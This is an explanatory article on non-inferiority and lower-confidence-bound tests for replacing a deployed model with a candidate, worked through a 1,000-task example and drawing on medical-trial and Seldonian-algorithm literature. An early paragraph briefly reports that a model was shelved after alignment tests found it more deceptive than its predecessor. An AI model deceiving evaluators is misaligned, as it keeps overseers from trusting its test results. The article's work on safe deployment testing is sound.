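# Statistical tests for replacing a model only when it is no worse than its fallback

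## The decision to replace a model, and the statistics it needs

A statistical test for model replacement is a rule for deciding whether a new model (the candidate) may replace the one in use (the incumbent). The rule is written down before anyone looks at the test results. Both models attempt the same tasks, and the rule turns their scores into one of two outputs, approve (deploy the candidate) or abstain (keep the incumbent). The rule is meant to cap the probability of replacing the incumbent with a worse model. The model can be a language model, a medical classifier, or a policy, which in reinforcement learning (training by reward) means a rule for choosing actions.

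The decision to replace a model rests on limited evidence. The candidate has scored better on a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, but the deployed system will handle far more, and the better score may be luck. OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it did so because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests and showed more deception than its predecessor.

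Suppose a candidate model and the incumbent attempt the same 1,000 tasks, each of which a model either passes or fails. Only the candidate passes 60 of them, only the incumbent passes 30, and the two agree on the other 910. The candidate wins 60 tasks and loses 30, for an observed net gain of 30 tasks, or 3 percentage points. This gain is the same however the 910 divide between tasks both models pass and tasks both fail. If both pass 700, the incumbent's pass rate is 73% and the candidate's is 76%. If both pass 500, the rates are 53% and 56%.

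### From the observed gain to the true improvement

The 3 points describe these 1,000 tasks, whereas the decision concerns every task the model will meet. A model's expected score is its average over that whole population of tasks and, if its answers vary from run to run, over the runs as well. The true improvement, written Δ, is the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's. Let D be the paired difference, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same task. In the example D is +1 on 60 tasks, −1 on 30 and 0 on 910. Then

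Δ = E[D], with the estimate D̄ = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n,

where E stands for the average over the population and n is the number of test tasks. Here D̄ is 0.03. Nobody observes Δ itself.

Sampling noise is the part of D̄ that comes from which tasks happened to be sampled and from random variation in each run. A second set of 1,000 tasks from the same population might give a gain of 2 points, or of 4. Gaps of this size are often too small to interpret. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared five open-weight language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four standard benchmarks, which makes 40 pairings. In seven of these pairings, the two models were within 2 points of each other. In six of the seven, none of the four statistical tests used could distinguish the gap from noise. In the other one, the tests disagreed.

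Evaluators also tend to underestimate the noise, whose typical size is the standard error. Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, according to the literature review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Most simple formulas for the standard error assume that the tasks are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every test task is drawn from the same population. For the result to apply to deployment, that must be the population of tasks the model will handle there. "Independent" means that drawing one task does not influence which others are drawn. Ten paraphrases of one question violate independence. A model that fails the first will probably fail most of the rest, so the ten provide little more information than one.

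Confidence intervals can be far less reliable than stated when their formulas ignore clusters of related observations, such as many measurements from one patient. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated clusters of 100 to 300 strongly correlated observations and computed 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. When all pairs of observations within a cluster were equally correlated, intervals that ignored the clusters often contained the true value in only 20 to 40% of runs. Formulas that treated the cluster as the unit raised this to close to 95%. The 1,000-task example assumes that the tasks are i.i.d.

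### Hypotheses, bounds and the two kinds of error

A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might refute. In the most familiar kind of test, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference at all, which makes the test a poor fit for a replacement decision. If it finds no significant difference between candidate and incumbent, there may simply have been too few tasks to detect one. *Null regions* (Smiley, Glazier and Shoda, 2023) makes this point about medical treatments, and adds that a significantly worse result may reflect a loss too small to matter.

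The remedy is to reverse the hypotheses and give them a margin. The team first fixes a tolerance, ε, the largest loss of expected score that it will accept. The tolerance can be zero. The two hypotheses are then

- null: Δ < −ε, the candidate is worse than allowed;
- alternative: Δ ≥ −ε, the candidate is good enough.

(Many authors include the boundary case Δ = −ε in the null, which makes no practical difference. Medical papers also often use Δ for the margin itself, which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures.) The burden of proof is now on the candidate, so if the team has too little data to reject the null, the incumbent stays.

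"Good enough" is a weaker property than "as good". Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, give the example of a margin of 3 and a confidence interval for the difference that runs from −2.7 to −1.5. The whole interval lies above −3, so the new treatment meets the standard, but it also lies below zero, so the new treatment is worse than the old one. A team that would be unhappy to approve such a candidate has chosen too large a margin and should probably set it at zero.

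The p-value is the probability that a candidate exactly at the limit of what the team allows would produce a result at least as favourable as the one observed. The calculation uses this limiting case because a worse candidate would produce such a result less often. When the tolerance is zero, a shuffling test can estimate the p-value. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, includes a test of this type. The test swaps the labels "candidate" and "incumbent" at random on each task, recomputes the difference in scores, and repeats this many times. The proportion of shuffles whose difference exceeds the observed one estimates the p-value. A small value means that luck alone would rarely produce so large a gain. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the candidate is worse.

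Because the p-value depends on the tolerance, the team has to fix the tolerance before it sees the data. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared compressed code-writing models on 542 tasks with a tolerance of 3 percentage points, about 16 tasks, and reports choosing that tolerance after seeing the data. At two model sizes, the test of a compressed version against the most precise one gave an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the customary threshold of 0.05. Widening the tolerance by a fraction of a point would probably have made both versions pass.

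A one-sided lower confidence bound leads to the same decision in a form that is easier to read. It is a number L, computed from the data, that lies at or below the true improvement with a stated probability:

Pr(L ≤ Δ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, this is a 95% lower bound. The test approves the candidate when L is above −ε. If the candidate is worse than allowed, Δ is below −ε, so the test can approve it only when L is above Δ. By definition, the probability of that is at most δ. If the procedure were repeated many times with fresh tasks each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or below Δ. The 95% describes this long-run rate, not the probability that a particular bound is correct. The rule needs no upper bound because a candidate that is much better than expected is not a problem.

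The team can still make two mistakes: approving a candidate whose true loss exceeds the tolerance (a false approval), or keeping the incumbent when the candidate is good enough. The error level δ, which the team chooses, is the highest probability of a false approval that it permits. Power is the probability of approving a candidate that is good enough. A low δ is easy to achieve on its own, since a rule that always abstains never makes a false approval, but such a rule has no power. Power grows with the number of tasks and with how far the candidate's true improvement is above −ε, and it shrinks as the paired differences become noisier.

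### Separate data for choosing and for testing

These definitions assume that the team chose its candidate before it had the test data. In practice, a team builds many versions and picks the one with the best score, which biases that score upward as an estimate of the version's true performance. If twenty candidates are each exactly as good as the incumbent, some will score higher by luck on any shared set of tasks, and the team will pick the luckiest. The winner's observed gain is then the largest of twenty random errors, even though its true improvement is zero.

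*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains how testing more than one policy on the same data can raise the error rate. If an algorithm tests two policies, each at level δ, and returns one that passes, an error in either test can make the result wrong, so its error rate can be as high as 2δ. A realistic search covers far more than two policies, so its error rate can be higher still.

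Their solution is to divide the data before the search begins. They use the development data to build candidates and choose among them, then use the certification data once, to test the single candidate that the search delivers. Since the certification tasks played no part in the choice, their chance features cannot have favoured the winner, and the usual formulas for a fixed candidate apply again. The 1,000 tasks in the example are certification data because nobody used them to build or choose the candidate.

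Each task used for development is one fewer for certification. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of their data into the search and four-fifths into the test. They found that with very little data the search tends to overfit, choosing a policy that does extremely well on the development data and then fails the test. Moving more data into development helps, but it leaves fewer tasks for certification, which pushes the lower bound further below the estimate. No single ratio is right for every problem, but a bad ratio reduces the test's power without affecting its error level, so a team can choose the ratio by judgement as long as it does so in advance.

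### Origins

The reversed hypothesis comes from medicine. When an effective treatment for a deadly disease already exists, giving patients a placebo is unethical, so researchers have to compare a new drug with the old one. A slightly less effective drug may also be worth having if it has fewer side effects. Such trials were called clinical equivalence trials before "non-inferiority" became the usual term. Laster and Johnson (2002), in *Non‐inferiority trials*, credit Blackwelder (1982) with the one-sided test, which aims to reject the hypothesis that the standard therapy is better by a specified amount.

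The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), calls for a margin fixed in advance and typically uses a one-sided error level of 0.025. It shows how a margin can be derived with the case of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, whose makers had to compare it with an older drug, streptokinase. Pooled placebo trials indicated that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a cautious lower estimate of 2.1 points. The evaluation allowed a new drug to lose at most half of that lower estimate, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. A trial then ruled out an increase in mortality larger than the margin, and reteplase was approved. By 2022 the method was routine, and Smiley and colleagues count more than 1,500 medical publications from that year that refer to non-inferiority testing.

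In machine learning a closely related guarantee appeared in work on reinforcement learning. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues takes a performance floor and an error level from the user, and returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found". If the floor is the performance of the policy already in use, this is a replacement test. (The algorithm judges the new policy from records of older ones, a separate difficulty with its own methods.)

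Two years later Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, widened the idea from poor performance to any undesirable behaviour that a user can measure. They called algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D now stands for the whole data set, a(D) for the model that the algorithm a produces from it, and g for a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. In one demonstration the algorithm predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams, under the constraint that the average prediction error for men and for women differ by no more than 0.05 grade points.

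Thomas, da Silva and colleagues published a version of the framework in *Science* in November 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The paper describes the earlier methods as a restricted case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a drop in the main objective. Model replacement fits the same form, with g equal to the candidate's loss minus the tolerance, or −Δ − ε. When the algorithm finds no solution, the incumbent stays in place.

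## What the guarantee promises, and why never approving satisfies it

The guarantee is a property of the test, and it holds before anyone collects data. Let P be the unknown distribution that generates the test data, and Δ(P) the candidate's true improvement under it. A test is valid at error level δ if

Pr(approve) ≤ δ for every P with Δ(P) < −ε.

The team does not know how noisy the scores are, how often the two models disagree, or how far below the tolerance a bad candidate lies, so the limit has to hold whatever these values are. "Every P" means every distribution that meets the test's stated assumptions, such as independent tasks and scores between 0 and 1.

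Some methods offer a weaker guarantee. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off, as in advertising or medical referrals. It requires asymptotic safety, which caps the probability of adopting a worse policy as the amount of data approaches infinity. With a finite sample, that probability can be somewhat above the cap.

The error level δ refers to a long-run rate over fresh sets of tasks, like the 95% of a confidence bound. If a candidate is harmful, meaning worse than allowed, a valid test with δ = 0.05 would approve it on at most about 50 of 1,000 such sets. The error level is not the probability that a particular model is harmful, which, as Thomas and colleagues point out, can only be 0 or 1.

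### The test that always abstains

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, state the guarantee in terms of the model in use after the test:

Pr(the deployed model is worse than allowed) ≤ δ.

If the test abstains, the incumbent stays in use. It cannot be worse than allowed, because its improvement over itself is exactly zero and the tolerance is zero or more, so no data are needed to check it. Running the incumbent again to compare it with itself would only add noise, since a language model that samples its answers can score differently on two runs of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reusing the incumbent's recorded outputs.

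A test that always abstains always deploys the incumbent. Its probability of a false approval is therefore zero for every distribution and every δ, even with no test tasks. Any test that sometimes approves a candidate on noisy evidence has a higher probability of a false approval.

Thomas and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every constraint, because their framework counts that output as acceptable. (The 2017 paper prints the inequality for this output with the sign reversed, which would make the output unacceptable. The 2019 version corrects the sign and calls such an algorithm "trivially Seldonian".) Thomas and colleagues respond that the designer also chooses an objective, which measures how useful an algorithm is, and looks for the most useful algorithm that satisfies the constraints. A well-chosen objective gives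 a low value to an algorithm that never finds a solution, so the designer has a reason to look for a better one.

This is a fair answer, but it relies entirely on the objective to make an algorithm useful. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, and they call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, even if it does poorly on the objective. Knowing only that a test is valid doesn't tell us whether it will ever approve anything.

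A team can also unintentionally build a test that never approves an update. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and allowed an update to lose at most 3 points of accuracy on any of the ten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. The test kept the incumbent in all five runs, and again in a second experiment whose proposed updates had slightly higher average accuracy. To pass at a 5% error level, an update would have needed an observed gain of about 38 points on every digit. No update could have achieved this, because the incumbent was already right about 95% of the time.

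### Tests that ignore performance

A data-blind test approves each candidate with a fixed probability q, regardless of measured performance. Always abstaining is the simplest such test, with q = 0. A data-blind test approves a harmful candidate with probability q, so it is valid only if q is at most δ. It approves an excellent candidate with the same probability, so its power is also at most δ.

With δ = 0.05, a test that ignores the data and approves one candidate in twenty at random is valid. A test that ignores the data and uses no randomness must approve either every candidate or none. Approving every candidate breaks the guarantee, so the only valid choice is to approve none.

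A test can examine thousands of measurements and still do no better than approving at random. If the measurements follow the same distribution for good candidates as for harmful ones, the test approves both at the same rate. Power above δ requires data whose distribution depends on how good the candidate is.

### How far data can raise power

The size of that dependence sets a limit on power. Take one candidate that is good enough and another that is barely unacceptable, with Δ just below −ε. Let P₁ be the distribution of the test data that the good candidate would produce, and P₀ the distribution for the unacceptable one. The total variation distance between them, as defined in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

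TV(P₀, P₁) = the largest value of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| over all events A.

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no data set could have come from both. It also measures how well a player can do in a guessing game. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two distributions, draws a data set from it, and asks the player which distribution it came from. The best possible player is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 50% when the distance is 0 and 100% when it is 1. This follows because the distance equals one minus the smallest sum of the two error rates that any test can achieve, an identity given in *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on privacy for images.

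The limit on power takes one more step. Let A be the event that the test approves. Its probability under P₁ is the power, and its probability under P₀ is the probability of a false approval, which is at most δ. The two probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance, so

power = P₁(A) ≤ P₀(A) + TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ δ + TV(P₀, P₁).

Privacy researchers use the same inequality. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) uses it to limit how reliably an attacker can detect whether a model's training data included a particular record.

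For a data-blind test the distance is zero, so the inequality gives the earlier result that power is at most δ. No further analysis of the same data can raise the limit, because any event defined on the processed data is also an event on the raw data. The limit applies to every unacceptable candidate, so the one hardest to distinguish from the good candidate sets the lowest limit on power.

So no test can reliably approve every candidate that is good enough. A candidate that only just meets the standard produces almost the same data as one that just misses it, so its chance of approval is barely above δ. A test's power therefore means little unless the size of the improvement is also given.

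In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the candidate won 60 and lost 30, so the observed gain has a standard error of about 0.94 points. Suppose the true improvement is 3 points, the tolerance is zero, and the observed gain follows a normal distribution. The distance from a barely unacceptable candidate is then about 0.89, so at δ = 0.05 no test based on the observed gain can have power above 0.94. The ordinary one-sided test comes very close to this limit. With 100 tasks, the distance falls to 0.38 and the limit to 0.43, while the ordinary test has power of 0.26.

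As the 100-task case shows, the inequality can be loose. It only sets an upper limit on power, and even the ordinary test, which is the best possible one in this normal model, can fall short of that limit. The gap is widest at small error levels, as *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* notes before deriving a tighter bound for them. With 100 tasks and δ = 0.001, the inequality allows power of up to 0.39, but the best test achieves only about 0.02.

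### Most approved candidates can be harmful

Setting δ = 0.05 does not guarantee that at most 5% of approved candidates are harmful, though people easily read it that way. Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee is not conditional on an upgrade being released.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates, of which 950 are harmful and 50 are good enough. At δ = 0.05, the test approves up to 47.5 harmful candidates on average. If its power is 0.5, it also approves 25 good ones. Up to 66% of the approved candidates (47.5 of 72.5) are then harmful, even though the guarantee holds. The team probably wants to know what share of the approved candidates is harmful, but δ limits only the share of the 950 harmful candidates that the test approves.

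The proportion depends on the test's power and on how many of the candidates were good. The table gives average numbers for δ = 0.05, assuming the test approves every harmful candidate as often as the guarantee allows.

| Candidates tested | Power | Harmful approved | Good approved | Harmful share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 harmful, 50 good | 0.05 (data-blind) | 47.5 | 2.5 | 95% |
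| 950 harmful, 50 good | 0.5 | 47.5 | 25 | 66% |
| 950 harmful, 50 good | 0.9 | 47.5 | 45 | 51% |
| 500 harmful, 500 good | 0.5 | 25 | 250 | 9% |

Approval multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by the ratio of power to the false approval rate. With power of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this ratio is 10, so odds of 50 to 950 become 25 to 47.5. For the data-blind test the ratio is 1, so its approvals give no information about whether a candidate is good. Low power therefore causes a team to miss improvements and also makes each approval weaker evidence.

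These figures are a worst case. A candidate far below the tolerance usually passes much less often than one just below it, so the harmful share may be much smaller. A team that wants to limit that share needs methods that control error over a series of updates.

### Finding no significant harm

A different mistake is to run the test in the wrong direction. Many teams look for a statistically significant regression and release the candidate if they find none. Zhang and colleagues call this a no-detected-harm rule. With D̄ for the observed gain, σ for its standard error and z for the multiplier that sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%), they compare it with two other rules:

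- point estimate: approve if D̄ ≥ −ε;
- no detected harm: approve if D̄ + zσ ≥ −ε;
- non-inferiority: approve if D̄ − zσ ≥ −ε.

The no-detected-harm rule approves the candidate unless the test detects harm. Its error guarantee limits the probability of blocking a good candidate but does not protect users from a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate whose true loss is 20 points, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. Under a normal model, the probability of approving this candidate is 0.558 with the no-detected-harm rule and 0.00083 with the non-inferiority rule.

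More noise makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass. If the standard error doubles to 20 points, the rule approves the same candidate about 81% of the time. As the noise grows without limit and the data become worthless, the probability of approval approaches 95% under this rule, but 5% under the correct one, the non-inferiority rule. A team that uses the wrong rule can therefore improve its candidate's chances by testing on fewer tasks.

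The simulations in the same paper include a less extreme candidate, whose true loss is 2.2 points, just above the tolerance of 2. Each of 20,000 trials used 512 test examples from a single slice (a subgroup of tasks fixed in advance). The no-detected-harm rule released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials, and the point-estimate rule released it in 41.2%. An exact non-inferiority test at a 5% error level released it in 2.9%.

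When only one of 32 slices was harmed, the no-detected-harm rule did even worse, releasing the candidate in 99.7% of trials. The rule used a standard correction for testing many slices, which demands stronger evidence before calling any one result significant. This made harm harder to detect and so made release easier, whereas in most research the correction makes a test more cautious.

### What to require besides validity

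A valid test can still be useless, so a team needs further criteria. Power is the most direct, as long as the team states the size of improvement at which it measures power. Cho and colleagues use two others, expected improvement and calibration error.

Expected improvement is the average gain from running the procedure, counting an abstention as zero. For a single fixed candidate, it equals the probability of approval times Δ. The always-abstain test has an expected improvement of zero, so this measure could serve as the objective that Thomas and colleagues ask for. It cannot replace the guarantee, because a rule that approves everything has the highest expected improvement whenever the candidate is better than the incumbent and the lowest whenever it is worse.

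Calibration error is the gap between the permitted error rate and the rate at which the procedure actually adopts a worse policy. If the actual rate is far below the permitted one, the test is usually more cautious than it needs to be. In the one-slice simulation of Zhang and colleagues, a non-inferiority test built on a more conservative bound released the harmful candidate in only 0.36% of trials, although the error level allowed 5%. Such caution usually lowers the test's power. Cho and colleagues criticize earlier methods for improving policies on the same grounds, because their underpowered safety checks lead them to keep the baseline too often.

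Calibration alone is not enough either. A lottery that approves 5% of candidates at random has no calibration error on harmful candidates when δ = 0.05, but it is still useless. Calibration error is also uninformative when every available candidate is an improvement, because no procedure can then make a false approval and all of them have the same error.

### The case against a fixed error level

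Some economists reject fixing an error level first and then looking for power. Medical convention sets the probability of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5% or less, and the probability of missing a better one at 10 to 20%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that the theory of testing does not justify these numbers or tolerating one mistake more than the other. Fixing an error level also ignores the size of the loss, so a false approval that loses 10 points counts the same as one that loses a tenth of a point.

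The alternative that Manski favours is to minimise the maximum regret. Regret is the expected score of the better option minus the expected score that the decision rule achieves on average. For a replacement test it is

regret = Pr(wrong decision) × |Δ|.

Regret covers both missed improvements and false approvals, weighted by their size. The minimax-regret rule minimizes the worst-case regret over all possible values of Δ. For trials with bounded outcomes, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports that the simple empirical success rule, which chooses the treatment with the higher average outcome in the trial, comes close to the minimax-regret rule. In model replacement, that means approving any candidate with a positive observed gain.

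The empirical success rule needs far less data than a hypothesis test. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, calculated how many patients per treatment each rule needs to keep maximum regret at or below 0.01 when every outcome is a success or a failure. The empirical success rule needs 145, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 3,488, and one at the 1% level needs 7,963.

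The tests do so badly on this measure because they reject many real improvements. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) compares a test with the empirical success rule at 145 patients per treatment. The rule's regret peaks when the treatments differ by about 3 percentage points, where it picks the worse one about 35% of the time. The test's regret peaks at a difference of about 8 points, where it picks the worse one about 60% of the time. Multiplying each difference by its error rate gives a maximum regret of roughly 1 point for the rule and 5 points for the test.

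The gap is smaller under other measures of regret, but it remains. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) squares the regret, which penalises large losses more heavily, and finds that a conventionally designed test needs about 12 times as many observations as the optimal rule.

Planning for high power does not fully answer the criticism. Manski and Tetenov consider a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. If the true improvement is 10 points, regret is about 2 points, because the test has a 20% chance of missing that gain. But the maximum regret is 3.4 points, which occurs at smaller improvements that the test misses more often.

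### The defence of asymmetric tests

One argument for a fixed error level is that the empirical success rule gives very little protection against replacing a model with a worse one. If a candidate is barely worse than the incumbent, the rule approves it almost half the time. Under the regret criterion, this is a minor fault because the loss is tiny, but it may matter more to a team that has promised its users no regressions.

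A false approval may also be harder to undo than a missed improvement. A team that wrongly keeps the incumbent can usually test the candidate again with more tasks, but some of the damage from deploying a harmful model may be permanent. Regret can account for this by giving more weight to each point lost through a false approval than to each point of improvement missed.

When the observed gain is normally distributed and the tolerance is zero, a one-sided test at the 5% level minimises maximum weighted regret only if a point lost through a false approval counts about 100 times as much as a point of missed gain. A weight of about 10 corresponds to an error level of 20%. A weight of 100 may be reasonable for a medical system that could injure patients, but it is much harder to defend for a product whose owners can undo a bad update within hours. Those owners should probably consider a higher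 δ than the customary 5%.

Minimax regret also has weaknesses as a guide to testing. *How Much to Experiment* (2026) examines experiments that try two options on part of a population and then give the apparent winner to the rest. Minimax regret gives no useful guidance on how many people to include unless the planner imposes a strong prior limit on how large the difference between the options can be. Even then, the recommended number can vary a great deal with the limit chosen.

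Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, defends one-sided tests on different grounds. The people who propose an innovation often know more about its quality than the regulator does, and they gain from approval even if the innovation is harmful. But they also have to pay for the data, so a strict test can discourage bad proposals. If a trial costs more than a twentieth of what approval is worth, a company that knows its drug is harmful expects to lose money by submitting it to a 5% test. The argument is weaker for AI developers who can run automated evaluations cheaply, because they lose little by submitting a doubtful candidate.

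## How paired scores become a decision

When the search is over, the team freezes the candidate's weights, prompt and sampling settings, along with the code that grades the answers. It also writes down the tolerance ε, the error level δ and the formula for the lower bound. The team then runs both models on the same n certification tasks, computes the lower confidence bound L from the paired differences D₁, …, Dₙ, and approves the candidate if L is above −ε.

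Statisticians have several formulas for the bound L that rest on different assumptions, and the choice of formula can change the decision. In the example of 1,000 tasks (60 wins, 30 losses and 910 ties for the candidate), with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0, the candidate replaces the incumbent under two standard methods but not under two others.

### Why both models attempt the same tasks

A team could test the candidate on one set of tasks and the incumbent on another, then compare the averages. The comparison would be much noisier, because one set might happen to be easier. With shared tasks, an easy task raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. If C is the candidate's score on a random task and B the incumbent's, the variance of their difference is

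Var(C − B) = Var(C) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(C, B).

The covariance, Cov(C, B), is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, as two versions of one model usually do. If each model is tested on a separate set of tasks, the covariance is zero and the two variances add.

Suppose both models pass 700 of the 1,000 tasks in the example, so that their pass rates are 76% and 73%. The variances of the two scores are 0.182 and 0.197, and their covariance is 0.145. Pairing lowers the variance of the difference in scores from 0.380 to 0.089, and the standard error of the observed gain from 1.95 points to 0.94. Under the normal approximation explained below, the lower bound on the gain is +1.4 points with pairing, so the incumbent is replaced. With two separate sets of 1,000 tasks and the same pass rates, the lower bound would be −0.2 points, and the incumbent would stay.

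For pass/fail scores, the variance simplifies to the share of tasks on which the models disagree, minus Δ². *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this to compressed or sped-up language models. In a typical case, both versions are about 50% accurate and disagree on about 10% of tasks. Treating the two accuracies as independent then makes the variance five times too large and the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

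Since ties don't show which model is better, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks on which the models are unlikely to disagree. They dropped almost half of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while keeping most of the disagreements. This saves computing time, but in a replacement test the team has to choose the tasks before seeing the certification results and rescale any tolerance above zero. If half the tasks are dropped and the models always agree on those, a loss of 1 point over all tasks is a loss of 2 points over the remaining half.

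### Hoeffding's bound

The most cautious of the common bounds uses only the average difference and the range of values that a difference could take. If scores lie between 0 and 1, differences lie between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, then gives

L = D̄ − 2 √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The method requires independent tasks and a range of possible score differences that the team knows in advance. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and holds for every sample size. Zhang and colleagues warn that the smallest and largest differences in the data are not valid limits for the range, because a more extreme difference may not have occurred yet.

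In the example, the subtracted margin is 2 × √(2.996/2000) = 0.077, so L is 0.030 − 0.077 = −0.047. The test abstains.

The margin from Hoeffding's bound is so wide because it has to cover the noisiest distribution the range allows, in which the models disagree on every task and the standard deviation is close to 1. In the example, they disagree on only 9% of tasks and the standard deviation is 0.30, but the bound doesn't use this information. If the team had scored the models on separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the margin would be 5.5 points instead of 7.7, because the bound accounts for the wider range of a paired difference but not for the noise that pairing cancels.

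### The empirical Bernstein bound

A bound that also uses the observed variance can take advantage of pairing. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved one for scores between 0 and 1. Stretched to differences between −1 and 1, it becomes

L = D̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 14 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the differences. The assumptions are the same as Hoeffding's. The formula has 2/δ where Hoeffding's has 1/δ because there are now two ways to go wrong: the average may be too high, or the sample variance may be too low. Each gets half of the permitted error.

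The square-root term shrinks when the models rarely disagree. The last term, which does not depend on the sample variance, allows for the possibility that this variance is too low because the sample missed some rare, large losses. It falls quickly as n grows, but it is the larger of the two terms when there are few tasks. At the level of disagreement in the example, Hoeffding's bound is tighter than this one below about 110 tasks.

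With V = 0.0892, the two terms are 0.026 and 0.017, so L is 0.030 − 0.043 = −0.013. The test abstains again, but only narrowly. Without the second term, L would be +0.004.

### The exact sign test

For pass/fail scores and a tolerance of zero, the team can avoid inequalities altogether. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a task on which they disagree is at most as likely to be a win for the candidate as a loss. The wins among the disagreements therefore behave like heads in tosses of a coin that is fair or biased towards tails. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins:

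p = Pr( Binomial(m, ½) ≥ W ),

where m is the number of disagreements and W the number of wins. The test approves if p is at most δ.

In the example, m is 90 and W is 60. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 90 tosses with probability 0.00103, so the replacement passes the test by a wide margin. It would also have passed with 54 wins, since a fair coin gives 54 or more heads about 3.7% of the time.

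The calculation is exact even when the models disagree on only a handful of tasks. Kübler and colleagues call it the exact one-sided McNemar test, after the statistician who proposed an approximate version in 1947. They use it in the opposite direction, counting losses to test whether a compressed model has become worse. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B that lost 0.79 points of accuracy over several benchmarks, the p-value was 0.000017. A replacement test has to count wins, because counting losses would make it a no-detected-harm rule.

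If the tolerance is above zero, the candidate may lose somewhat more often than it wins and still be good enough. Its wins should then be compared with a slightly biased coin, but the right bias depends on the unknown rate of disagreement. The fair-coin test remains valid, because evidence that Δ is above zero is also evidence that it is above −ε, but it gives the candidate no benefit from the tolerance. The right bias can be calculated if a difference can take only two values. Zhang and colleagues simulated differences of +0.2 or −0.2 with a tolerance of 0.02. A candidate exactly at the limit then has a positive difference 45% of the time, so they tested the count of positive differences against a coin with a 45% chance of heads.

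### The normal approximation and the t-test

The most widely used bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error:

L = D̄ − z s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent differences is approximately normal. The t-test replaces z with a slightly larger number to allow for the error in s. With 1,000 tasks that number is 1.646, and the two methods are practically the same.

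In the example, L is 0.030 − 1.645 × 0.0094 = +0.014, so the test approves.

The t-test is popular partly because it works with graded scores and any tolerance, and statisticians can extend it to measures that are not simple averages over tasks. Hong and colleagues use it to compare a candidate and a reference model on the F₁ score, which combines two kinds of classification error in one ratio. Their variance formula accounts for pairing and for clusters of related observations. The t-test is also common in software for safe learning. UMass' *Safety Test*, a programming tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, uses a t-test bound to decide whether to return the new solution or report that it found none.

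The normal bound's error level is only approximate, and the approximation can be poor when there are few disagreements, even for pass/fail scores. Suppose the candidate wins three of 1,000 tasks, loses none and ties on the rest. The normal bound is just above zero, which is enough to approve the candidate. The sign test's p-value is one in eight, the probability of three heads in three tosses of a fair coin, which is too high for approval.

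### Four answers from the same data

The last column of the table shows how many of the 90 disagreements the candidate would need to win to be approved under each method.

| Method | Result | Decision | Wins needed out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | L = −0.047 | abstain | 84 |
| Empirical Bernstein | L = −0.013 | abstain | 67 |
| Exact sign test | p = 0.001 | approve | 54 |
| Normal approximation | L = +0.014 | approve | 53 |

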